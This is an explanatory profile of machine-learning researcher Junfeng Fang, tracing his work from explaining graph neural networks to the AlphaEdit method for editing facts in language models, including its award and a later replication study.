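# Junfeng Fang: from explaining graph neural networks to editing language models

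## Career, collaborators and the ideas behind the work

Junfeng Fang is a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mainly studies how to correct what a model has stored as fact and how to keep it from harmful behaviour. His best-known work is AlphaEdit, a method for changing stored facts, which won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. His earliest papers, written at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) before he turned to language models, were about explaining the predictions of graph neural networks.

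### Networks, explanations and edits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come out right, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. An input passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to turn one vector of numbers into another. The vector at an intermediate layer is called a hidden representation. The weights are the same for every input, but each input produces its own hidden representations, which last only until the calculation ends. Some of Fang's later methods change the weights, while others change only the hidden representations.

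A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes and the edges between them. A molecule is the usual example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The network represents each node as a vector, and each layer updates that vector by combining it with those of the node's neighbours. After a few layers, every node's vector carries some information about its surroundings. The network uses these vectors to predict a property of the graph, such as whether the molecule is toxic.

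A large language model takes text, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by doing this over and over. Inside it, the representation of a token grows by addition from layer to layer. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the step at layer $l$ as

$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the representation from the layer below. The term $a^l$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m^l$ comes from the feed-forward block, which consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Many researchers regard the second matrix as a kind of lookup table for facts, so most methods for editing facts work on the feed-forward block.

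Neither kind of network produces predictions in a way that a person can readily check. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt, made after training, to identify which parts of an input or of the model produced a given prediction. For a molecule, it might be a small cluster of atoms and bonds. Proposing such a cluster is much easier than knowing whether it is the right one, because there is usually no record of which atoms the network relied on.

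Model editing changes particular facts or behaviours of a trained model without retraining it. Some facts a model learns during training are wrong from the start and others go out of date, and further training on corrected text takes a lot of time and computing. Researchers in this area write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The example in AlphaEdit is "The latest Olympic Game", "was held in" and "Paris", which will need a new object after the Los Angeles games of 2028. After a good edit, the model gives the new answer however the user words the question, and the rest of its knowledge is unchanged.

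Fang and colleagues divide the existing methods into those that alter a small share of the weights and those that leave the weights alone and attach extra modules. AlphaEdit alters weights and belongs to a family called locate-then-edit, in which the researcher first finds the weights that store a fact and then adds a computed change to them. Finding those weights is a problem of explanation, since the researcher has to work out which part of a model is responsible for an answer. Fang's early and later subjects are therefore more closely related than they look from the titles, though neither of his published biographies draws the connection.

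### From USTC to Singapore

Fang's earliest dated papers are three from 2023, all on GNNs. He was first author of two, according to *Junfeng Fang*, his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, which preserves author order. One was on producing explanations and appeared at the data-mining conference WSDM, and the other was on testing them and appeared at NeurIPS. He was sixth of seven authors on the third paper.

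This was almost certainly doctoral work, but the evidence is indirect, because Fang's biographies give no doctoral university, supervisor, thesis title or graduation date. Fang was affiliated with USTC at the time. Xiang Wang, a professor there, co-authored every paper that Fang led up to August 2024, and Xiangnan He, who heads the laboratory Wang belongs to, co-authored all but one. AlphaEdit lists the same two professors as its corresponding authors. Supervisors in this field tend to be credited in these ways.

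The fuller of the two biographies dates from July 2025 and appears in *NLPCC 2025 Tutorial主题及讲者揭晓* (2025), the China Computer Federation's (CCF) announcement of tutorial topics and speakers for NLPCC, its yearly conference on natural language processing. CCF had invited Fang to give a tutorial on model editing. The biography describes him as a first-year postdoctoral researcher in the NExT Lab at NUS, supervised by Tat-Seng Chua and working on knowledge editing and safety alignment (getting a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend). It also credits him with nearly ten first-author papers at leading venues in two years, and with several oral papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, the small share of accepted papers that get a talk on the main programme. It lists his honours as the ICLR award and China's National Scholarship, a state prize for students. Speakers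 usually write these notes themselves, and this one does not name the oral papers, so it is best read as self-description.

Fang most likely moved from USTC to NUS between October 2024 and April 2025. He was in the first year of his post in July 2025, so he cannot have started much before the summer of 2024. AlphaEdit, his paper with Jiang and colleagues, suggests a later start, because its first version, from October 2024, lists only USTC as his affiliation. The third version lists NUS, the April 2025 version lists both, and the ICLR 2025 proceedings version lists only USTC again. These affiliations are not strong evidence, since researchers often keep the name of the institution where they did the work, which would explain the proceedings version.

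Fang was still at NUS in October 2026. He is fourth author and one of three corresponding authors of *DNAlign* (2026), a safety paper by Dang, Zhao and colleagues. The paper's biography of him describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at NUS with more than 30 papers in leading conferences and journals. His listed interests still include safety, but systems of agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) have replaced knowledge editing since the previous year's description.

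There is little information about Fang beyond these notes. He seems to keep no personal homepage. The USTC laboratory's page for *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), has profile entries for Wang and Xiangnan He but not for Fang. There is no sign of a post after the one at NUS.

### How much he has written, and in what role

The *Junfeng Fang* page of csauthors.net, a site that compiles publication lists, has at least 71 entries for 2023 to 2025, with three in the first year, 20 in the second and 48 in the third. Five titles, including AlphaEdit, appear twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper, which leaves 66 separate works. Of the 71 entries, 37 are preprints and 34 are conference or journal papers. The 34 papers fit reasonably well with the "over 30" in the 2026 biography, though people may disagree about which venues count as leading. All three entries from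 2023 concern GNNs, compared with about five of the 48 from 2025.

Fang led only some of the papers that carry his name. In August 2024 dblp listed 12 entries for him, with Fang as first author on five, or four if two versions of one paper are counted once. AlphaEdit brings that to five, so the "nearly ten" in his NLPCC biography is right only if he led several more papers in the following year or if shared first authorships are counted generously. He later led a smaller share. The ACL Anthology, which covers the main conferences on language processing, lists 14 papers from 2024 to 2026 on its *Junfeng Fang* page. He is first author of one, a 2024 paper on interactions between molecules, and on most of the others his name is in the middle of the author list or near its end. Papers with his name on them are therefore often mainly other people's work, which is common for researchers who have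 finished a doctorate and begun to advise students.

Another Junfeng Fang, at East China Normal University, works on perovskite solar cells. No solar-cell papers appear in the computer-science lists, but csauthors.net gives titles without authors, and a few of its 71 are far from the computer scientist's usual subjects, such as one on forecasting the earth system. The total is therefore only a rough measure of how much Fang has published.

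### The co-authors

Xiang Wang and Xiangnan He set the direction of the early work. According to his page at the USTC Lab for Data Science, Wang aims to make deep learning trustworthy by improving its interpretability, generalization and robustness, mostly for applications where the data form a graph, such as recommendation and financial fraud detection. Xiangnan He, who heads the laboratory, is closer to information retrieval and recommender systems, according to his own page there. Fang's first two papers as lead author, on explanations and on whether they survive a robustness test, fall clearly within Wang's programme. An Zhang co-wrote both, as well as a 2025 paper on editing language models.

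Kun Wang and Guibin Zhang had another interest, training graph networks with less computation. Kun Wang led the 2023 paper on finding small subnetworks that can do the work of a whole GNN, on which Fang was sixth author. Zhang led a paper on training GNNs with most of the graph's edges removed. EXGC, a 2024 paper that Fang led with both of them as co-authors, combined the two interests by using explanation methods to help shrink a large training graph into a small one. Kun Wang stayed with the group when it changed subject, and is third author of AlphaEdit.

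Houcheng Jiang is Fang's most important collaborator on the editing work. Jiang and Fang share first authorship of AlphaEdit as equal contributors, and its code is in Jiang's repository. Jiang was also first author, with Fang second, of *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*. Like AlphaEdit, it addresses the tendency of a model to forget things and eventually break down after many edits in a row.

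Baolong Bi worked on updating facts by putting them in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Even with the new fact in the prompt, a model's answers often still follow its training data. Bi led two 2025 papers on this problem, and Fang is a middle author on both. One presents DeCK, a decoding method that compares the model's scores for the next token with and without the new fact in the prompt, and uses the difference to favour the new fact. The other, Context-DPO, trains models on pairs of answers, one faithful to the supplied text and one that ignores it. Bi is also a co-author of Jiang's paper on sequential editing, so these groups overlap a good deal.

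Chua began working with Fang before Fang moved to Singapore. He was the last author of Fang's 2023 WSDM paper, at least a year before Fang could have started the postdoc, and he is also the last author of AlphaEdit. He holds a chair in computing at NUS and co-directs NExT, a joint research centre of NUS and Tsinghua University. Yunshan Ma, who completed a doctorate under Chua in 2022 and then worked at NExT, is another NUS co-author on AlphaEdit. The author list doesn't show which ideas came from Singapore and which from USTC. NUS Computing announced the prize in a notice titled *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025*, which mentions no other author.

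Since the move, Fang has again gained new collaborators. Haiyun Guo co-authored four of the papers in the ACL Anthology's list, including two about models that take both images and text and describe things that are not in the picture. Jisheng Dang, who led DNAlign, was a research fellow under Chua before going to Lanzhou University. DNAlign borrows AlphaEdit's central mathematical device, the null-space projection.

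## Explaining graph neural networks, and the turn to language models, 2023 to 2024

Methods for explaining a GNN's predictions are called explainers. Most score each edge of the input graph by its importance to the prediction and keep the highest-scoring edges as the explanatory subgraph. SA, among the simplest, uses the gradient as the score, which measures how sharply the output changes when an edge changes slightly. GNNExplainer, one of the best known, multiplies each edge by an adjustable number and tunes those numbers until a small part of the graph is enough to reproduce the prediction. In his first two papers as lead author, Fang tried to fix this scoring method and then to find a fair way to judge the explanations it produces.

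### Explaining the graph and the network together

Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule as toxic, and an explainer picks out its cyano group, a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom. In *Cooperative Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a chemist still doesn't know which parts of the network respond to that group. They also object that explainers test a candidate subgraph by feeding it to the trained GNN on its own. The GNN was trained on whole graphs, so its output for a subgraph may be unreliable. A network suited to subgraphs would test them better, but training one requires already knowing the right subgraphs.

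Their method, CGE, gets around this by alternating. An ordinary explainer first chooses a subgraph. CGE then looks for the part of the GNN that matters for that subgraph, and the explainer chooses again using only that part. The second step borrows from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could match it if trained alone. CGE gives every weight a score, which starts out higher for larger weights, and tunes the scores to minimise

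$\ell\big(Y, f(M_1 \odot A \mid M_2 \odot \Theta)\big) + \gamma \lVert M_2 \rVert_1$

Here $A$ holds the graph's edges and $\Theta$ the GNN's weights, while $M_1$ and $M_2$ are masks that switch edges and weights on or off. The first term is the gap between the target prediction $Y$ and the prediction from the masked graph and masked network. The second term penalizes keeping many weights. After each round, CGE discards the low-scoring weights and restores the others to full strength, until the network shrinks to a preset size. Fang and his co-authors call the remaining units neurons, but they are connections, because $M_2$ has one entry per weight.

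They added CGE to six existing explainers and tested it on three datasets. One consists of 3,000 synthetic graphs, each with a house, a cycle or a grid attached, which the GNN has to identify. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The third has 70,000 handwritten digits converted into graphs. Every explainer improved on every measure, though often by less than the variation between runs. On Mutagenicity, the accuracy of predictions from the subgraph alone, averaged over subgraph sizes, rose from 0.845 to 0.875 for GNNExplainer and from 0.902 to 0.913 for SubgraphX, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.09.

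The gains were sometimes larger when Fang and colleagues shrank the graph and the network together, alternating between the two. Compared with running the same explainer and then ordinary lottery-ticket pruning, this raised accuracy on Mutagenicity from 0.667 to 0.752 with GNNExplainer, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 with SA.

They also found that graphs of the same class shared more than 80% of the connections they relied on, against about 30% for graphs of different classes. On the synthetic graphs, the subnetwork of connections belonging to a class classified at least 84% of that class's graphs correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a subnetwork that labeled every graph "cycle" would classify all the graphs with cycles correctly.

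A more basic problem is that the accuracy figures for subgraph quality come from feeding each subgraph alone into the trained GNN, a procedure that is unreliable according to the paper's own argument.

### A score based on robustness

Fang's next paper, *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is about that difficulty. In its example, a GNN correctly classifies a molecule as mutagenic. The molecule contains an amino group (NH₂), which is responsible, and a chlorine atom bonded to carbon (C–Cl), which is not. Suppose an explainer wrongly picks C–Cl. The usual test deletes everything else and feeds C–Cl to the GNN, which still classifies it as mutagenic, so the wrong explanation passes. C–Cl alone is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the GNN was trained on, and the GNN's predictions on such inputs are erratic.

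Some researchers had used a second model to generate a complete molecule around the fragment, then tested that instead. But the molecules with chlorine in this dataset always contain an amino group too, so the generator tends to add one, and the amino group's effect is attributed to C–Cl.

Fang and colleagues leave the molecule nearly whole and damage it slightly outside the explanation. If the explanation contains what the GNN relies on, the damage should hardly matter. They first define the robustness of an explanation as the smallest number of edge changes elsewhere that would flip the prediction. That number is hard to find, and for a very good explanation it may not exist. The score they use in practice, OAR, is an average over random damage:

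1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and then reconstructs them, on the dataset the molecule comes from.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and delete a small random share of edges from the rest of the molecule. Repeat this to get a set of damaged copies.
3. For each copy $i$, record the probability $y_i$ that the GNN gives to the original class, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error $L_i$.
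4. Compute the score $s = \sum_i w_i y_i$, with weights $w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$.

The autoencoder does badly on graphs unlike its training data, such as a molecule with a broken carbon ring, so those copies count for less.

As an invented example, suppose the GNN gives the intact molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, and three damaged copies have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With the amino group held fixed, the copies might get probabilities of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.80, for a score of 0.91. With C–Cl held fixed instead, the deletions can damage the amino group. If that happens in the first copy, its probability might drop to 0.20, lowering the score to 0.61. OAR can fairly compare only explanations of similar size, because an "explanation" consisting of the whole molecule would leave nothing to damage and would get a perfect score.

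Training the autoencoder takes 93.7% of OAR's running time on the digit graphs. A simplified version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and takes a plain average. It keeps the number of deletions small so that the copies stay close to real graphs.

Fang and his co-authors checked the scores on cases where the right answer was known, either from how the data were generated or from human knowledge. These cases came from Mutagenicity, the digit graphs and two further datasets, BA3 and TR3. The researchers ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the right edges that each one found, and then by each score. The table gives the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that each score put in the same order as recall.

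| Score | BA3 | TR3 | Digit graphs | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph fed in alone | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Generated graph | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A random ordering would agree on half the pairs, so on the digit graphs the two older scores did worse than guessing. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but OAR's advantage appears on all four datasets. It also appears when individual explanations are compared instead of explainers' averages, although the agreement is much weaker. On four datasets where the GNN classifies nodes, OAR's correlation with recall was 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for the score that feeds the GNN only the subgraph. Fang and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to rank subgraphs of digit graphs by how well they explained the prediction, and report that OAR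 and SimOAR came closest to the volunteers' rankings.

All these checks share a weakness, because recall and the volunteers' judgments measure agreement with a human account of why the label is right, and a GNN can reach the right label in some other way. An accurate explanation of such a GNN would have low recall. The paper concedes that the known answers may not match the GNN's decision process exactly. It also concedes that OAR moves some of the trust problem from the GNN to another opaque network, the autoencoder, and recommends SimOAR for that reason. SimOAR is still several times slower than the old test (0.84 milliseconds per graph on BA3, against 0.11), but that seems acceptable.

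Fang and colleagues presented the work as a talk at NeurIPS, so it is presumably one of the oral papers mentioned in his 2025 biography. He was interested in the out-of-distribution problem before either paper. The reference list includes a 2022 manuscript he led, with no venue given, that approaches it through information theory.

Other work from this period gives more reasons to be cautious about explainers but does not settle whether OAR ranks them correctly. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) reports that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer produced substantially worse explanations when some of the graphs were randomly mislabeled. It also rejects one existing evaluation metric for such studies because the metric reached its best values on ambiguous labels.

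In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to a graph that alter the explanation but not the GNN's prediction. They found that common explainers often gave drastically different explanations after such changes. Fang's OAR measures a different kind of robustness, which is whether the prediction stays the same when the explanation is held fixed. An explainer could therefore score well on OAR for one molecule and still give a very different explanation for a nearly identical one.

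### Using explanations to save computing

An explanation can also be judged by whether it is useful. In *EXGC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used explainers to speed up graph condensation, which replaces a large training graph with a small synthetic one. (The preprint lists Xinglin Li first, with a note of equal contribution, while Fang's dblp entry lists Fang first.) An existing method, GCond, had already reduced a graph of Reddit posts from 153,932 nodes to 154. A GNN trained on the smaller graph reached 91.2% accuracy, against 93.5% for one trained on the original.

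GCond works by matching gradients, the directions in which training pushes the GNN's weights. It adjusts the features of the synthetic nodes until the small graph pushes the weights the same way as the large one. Since every feature of every synthetic node is an adjustable number, this gets slow as the graph grows. Li and colleagues first split the nodes into groups and updated one group at a time. After they had updated only 20% of the nodes, accuracy had on average already made 93.7% of its total improvement. With the same settings, though, test accuracy at that point ranged from 72.4% to 98.8%, depending on which nodes they updated first.

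So they used an explainer to choose. In formal terms, they look for a part $S_{sub}$ of the synthetic graph $S$ that maximises

$I(S_{sub}; \nabla') - \beta\, I(S_{sub}; S)$

where $\nabla'$ is the gradient from the synthetic graph and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours nodes that determine the gradient, and the second keeps the selection small. In practice, an explainer such as SA or GNNExplainer scores the synthetic nodes. Every 50 rounds the 5% with the highest scores join the training, which stops once the loss no longer falls.

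On Citeseer, a citation network, the time fell by a factor of 11.3, from about 3,010 seconds to 270, and accuracy rose from 63.98% to 67.45%. On Reddit, the time fell from about 5,300 seconds to 1,980, and accuracy barely changed.

Most of this speed comes from training a few nodes at a time and stopping early, not from the explainers. In the paper's control experiment on Citeseer, choosing nodes at random took about 280 seconds, nearly as fast as SA, while GNNExplainer took about 600. The explainers improve accuracy. SA gave better condensed graphs than random choice in about the same time, and a slower explainer, GSAT, gave the best. This is modest evidence that the explainers' scores reflect something real, and it doesn't depend on human judgement about the right explanation.

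### Molecules inside a language model

Fang's turn to language models overlapped with his work on graph neural networks. The preprint of *MolTC*, his first paper with a language model at its centre, came out in February 2024, the same month as *EXGC*. In *MolTC*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how two molecules interact, for example whether one drug changes the effect of another, or how much energy a substance releases when it dissolves. The paper does not deal with explanation, the subject of his earlier work.

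Language models usually receive a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that spells out its atoms and bonds, but they are poor at recovering the molecule's structure from it. MolTC adds the structure directly by using a GNN to turn each molecule into a set of vectors, one per atom. A second network, the projector, converts these into a fixed number of vectors that the language model can process like words. The language model, Galactica, was trained on scientific literature and receives the projected vectors for both molecules along with their SMILES strings. Fang and colleagues kept the strings because the model tended to mix up the two molecules without them.

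Training has two stages. In the first, the language model's weights stay frozen while the GNN and projector learn to provide the information it needs to describe each molecule's properties. In the second, the whole system learns to output those properties and then the interaction. For numerical answers, it first outputs a range and then a value within it, such as "above 3.0 and below 3.5" followed by 3.24791. The two molecules share one GNN throughout, but each gets its own projector in the second stage because their roles affect the result. For example, dissolving water in ethanol releases a different amount of energy from dissolving ethanol in water.

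The tests covered 12 datasets and more than four million pairs. On drug interactions from the DrugBank database, MolTC was right 95.98% of the time, about one percentage point better than the best GNN. Removing the SMILES strings lowered accuracy on drug interactions by 6.4 points, and skipping the description of each molecule lowered it by 2.0. On numerical tasks, skipping the range raised the error by 11% to 27%.

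Galactica's training text may have contained some of the answers, as Fang and his co-authors acknowledge. They reply that the model did much worse when given only text, which would be enough to identify a molecule and reproduce a memorised answer. This is good evidence that the graph input helps, but it does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memorisation. They accept that only new laboratory data would settle the question.

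### Which neurons produce an output

Fang returned to explanation later in 2024, this time of language models. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studies models that handle images as well as text. A neuron in such a model is usually one of the numbers that the feed-forward block computes between its two weight matrices. Neuron attribution scores each neuron's contribution to a particular output, such as the word "dog" in a caption, to find out what the neuron has learned to represent. Researchers had done a good deal of this for text-only models but much less for models with images, and the paper's method, NAM, is meant to fill that gap.

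The question is close to the one behind CGE, which also looked for the parts of the network responsible for a prediction. The basic procedure of scoring the parts and keeping the highest still applies, but much of the rest does not. CGE searched for a new subnetwork for every input, which is feasible for GNNs of two to six layers but hardly for a model with billions of weights. A chemist can also recognise an explanatory subgraph by looking at it, whereas a neuron means little until someone works out what it responds to. The checks on OAR depended on knowing the right answer in advance, either because someone had attached a cycle to the graph or because chemists know that amino groups can cause mutations. Nobody has comparable answers for the neurons of a language model. The out-of-distribution problem probably does apply to language models, because switching off neurons to test their importance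 can give the later layers hidden representations unlike any that occurred in training, much as a lone C–Cl is unlike any molecule.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that earlier neuron attribution studies could only find neurons for single tokens and depended on the model's vocabulary, which is awkward for concepts that take several tokens to write. They instead model how groups of neurons jointly represent a concept. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which covers attribution and steering in models that handle images and text, cites NAM.

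Fang and colleagues also used NAM's scores to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Editing can test the scores even when the right neurons aren't known beforehand. Researchers change the high-scoring neurons and see whether the intended answer changes while other answers stay the same.

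## AlphaEdit: the method, the ICLR 2025 award and later tests

Neuron attribution can suggest where to edit a model, but not what to change there. AlphaEdit, first posted in October 2024, takes the location from earlier methods but calculates the new weights differently.

### The trade-off in earlier methods

Locate-then-edit methods have three steps. The first is to find the layers that matter most for recalling facts. Researchers add random noise to the model's hidden representations, then restore the originals bit by bit and see where the right answer comes back. In LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8.

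In the second step, the researchers treat the second feed-forward matrix, here called $W$, as a lookup table. Its input vector is the key $k$, which encodes the subject and relation, and its output vector is the value $v = Wk$, which encodes the answer. They adjust the value in small steps until the model gives the new answer. In the third step, they change $W$ so that the old key produces the new value.

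The third step causes the damage, because many other facts pass through the same matrix. MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2023, can insert thousands of facts and is the usual point of comparison. It looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$

The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the new facts, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ belong to facts that should stay the same. The first term is the error on new facts and the second is the error on old ones. Usually no change makes both zero, so MEMIT trades one error off against the other. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier methods put too much weight on the new facts. In sequential editing, the errors build up until the model forgets things and then stops writing sensibly. In one of their samples, MEMIT's edits included the false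 claim that Lower Assam is in Romania. Asked about getting there, the edited model repeated little more than the word "Romania".

### Projecting the change

AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the old answers alone, and then looks for the best of those. It works as follows:

1. Take 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia, written as subject, relation and object, and collect the model's keys for them in $K_0$. This is MEMIT's usual sample too.
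2. Compute $K_0K_0^T$, a much smaller matrix than $K_0$, and decompose it into perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved keys point that way.
3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. Treat the remaining ones, the columns of $\hat U$, as the null space.
4. Form the projection matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^T$. Multiplying a change by $P$ strips out whatever would alter the output for the preserved keys.
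5. Find the projected change that best fits the new facts.

The preservation term is now unnecessary. Fang and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$:

$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$

Both methods have an exact solution. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between the desired and current values, the two updates are

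$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$

$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$

The formulas are so similar that Fang and colleagues describe the projection as one extra line of code. It adds almost no time, since $P$ is the same for every edit. A batch of 100 edits to LLaMA3 took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 with MEMIT.

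A small invented example shows the effect. Let $W = [2, 0]$, and let the preserved key be $(1,0)$, so the old answer is 2. The new key, $(1,1)$, also gives 2 but should give 5. The smallest change that corrects it is $[1.5, 1.5]$, which also moves the old answer from 2 to 3.5. The null space here consists of changes to the second number only, so the projected change is $[0, 3]$, which makes the new answer 5 and leaves the old one at 2. AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the change halves it to $[0, 1.5]$, so the new answer reaches only 3.5.

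MEMIT's formula also gives $[0, 3]$ here, because with only one preserved key, an update can store the new fact without changing the old one. The methods differ when the preserved keys together have at least a small component in every direction. MEMIT then balances preserving old facts against storing new ones, while AlphaEdit ignores the directions in which the components are small.

### Where the guarantee stops

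Real keys seem to point in every direction. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^T$ typically has no zero eigenvalues, in which case the true null space contains only the zero change. The cut-off at 0.01 makes editing possible but the guarantee approximate. Suppose the example had a second preserved key, $(0, 0.05)$. Its direction has an eigenvalue of 0.0025, so AlphaEdit would ignore that direction, and the change $[0, 1.5]$ would move the key's answer from 0 to 0.075. Leaks this small can matter when there are thousands of them. Liu and colleagues tracked the total leak over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 and found that it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's.

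The projection can also block an edit. If the new key were $(2,0)$, it would lie entirely within the span of the preserved key, and no change to the second number of $W$ could affect its answer. Most keys will lie partly inside the span. If the part outside has length $c$, the formula closes $c^2/(1+c^2)$ of the gap on a first, single edit. That is half when $c$ is 1, as in the example, but only about 1% when $c$ is 0.1. AlphaEdit is meant to correct facts, but the old and new answers to a question share a key, so if the Wikipedia sample contains the outdated fact, AlphaEdit will protect it. A later variant, AlphaEdit+, is for conflicting facts.

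### What the paper found

The main experiment made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to each of three models: LLaMA3-8B and the older GPT-J and GPT2-XL. The edits came from two standard datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. In one CounterFact case, the edit moves Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland. Efficacy is the share of such edits after which the model gives "Poland" a higher probability than "Mexico". Generalization applies the same test to other wordings. Specificity checks whether the model still prefers "Mexico" for places such as Guadalajara. The CounterFact results, in per cent, were:

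| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT2-XL | Unedited | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
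| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

The size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. Its efficacy on LLaMA3 is 33 points above MEMIT's, but on GPT-J MEMIT's efficacy was already close to the maximum. The average improvement of 36.7% that the paper highlights doesn't show this difference. AlphaEdit preserves neighbouring facts better than MEMIT on all three models, but its specificity on LLaMA3 still falls by almost 22 points, a large drop for a method meant to preserve existing knowledge.

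The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which probably don't represent many neighbouring facts well. Fang and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they computed $K_0$ from a tenth of the usual data, specificity on LLaMA3 fell further, to 56.12, while efficacy was still 95.21.

ZsRE measures efficacy more strictly, requiring the new answer to be the model's top choice. AlphaEdit scored 94.47 on LLaMA3, against 34.62 for MEMIT and 86.05 for RECT, the next best method. Fang and colleagues also ran six general language tests on the edited LLaMA3. With AlphaEdit, its scores held up through 3,000 edits, while models edited by the other methods scored close to zero after 2,000. Adding the projection to MEMIT and two other methods improved their editing scores by 28% on average.

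A model edited with AlphaEdit can repeat the new fact but rarely draws conclusions from it. On questions that need the fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, GPT-J scored 5.03 after AlphaEdit and 3.35 after MEMIT.

### The award

AlphaEdit was one of three Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2025, and three more papers received honourable mentions. According to ICLR (2025), the committee began with 36 papers that had exceptional review scores or a recommendation from an area chair, a senior organiser of the reviewing. Its members picked finalists, read them all, and ranked them on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The other two winners were also about changing language models after their main training, one on why safety training is easy to undo and the other on how fine-tuning (further training on new examples) affects a model's other answers.

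The conference had accepted more than 3,600 papers, according to a notice from NUS Computing. The notice credits the work to Chua, although Fang and Jiang were the lead authors.

### The 2026 replication

In June 2026, two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan, published *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They ran the official code on the original three models and got nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity. On CounterFact with LLaMA3, for example, they got 99.25, 93.40 and 68.96. The ZsRE results matched as well. This is good evidence that AlphaEdit's main results table is sound.

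Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the text quality reported in AlphaEdit's paper. The paper measures quality by fluency, which penalizes repetition, and consistency, which compares the model's text with a Wikipedia article about the new answer. For the edited LLaMA3, Suresh and Hariharan got a consistency score of 3.44 instead of the paper's 32.40, and they found that the models wrote incoherently.

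It is not clear that editing caused the problem. The unedited LLaMA3 scored just 3.55 in Suresh and Hariharan's run, against 24.14 in the original paper, so something was wrong before the first edit. They suspect the repository's function for generating text, which seems to mishandle prompts of different lengths when it processes them together. A standard function brought the unedited model's scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan say they can't tell whether the remaining problem is in the code or in AlphaEdit. The original paper includes coherent samples, but too few to settle the question.

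Results on newer models were mixed. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.80 and specificity fell by only four points, and fairly well on two small Llama 3.2 models. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy on CounterFact was 48.85 and 45.25, close to the score of about 50 expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers.

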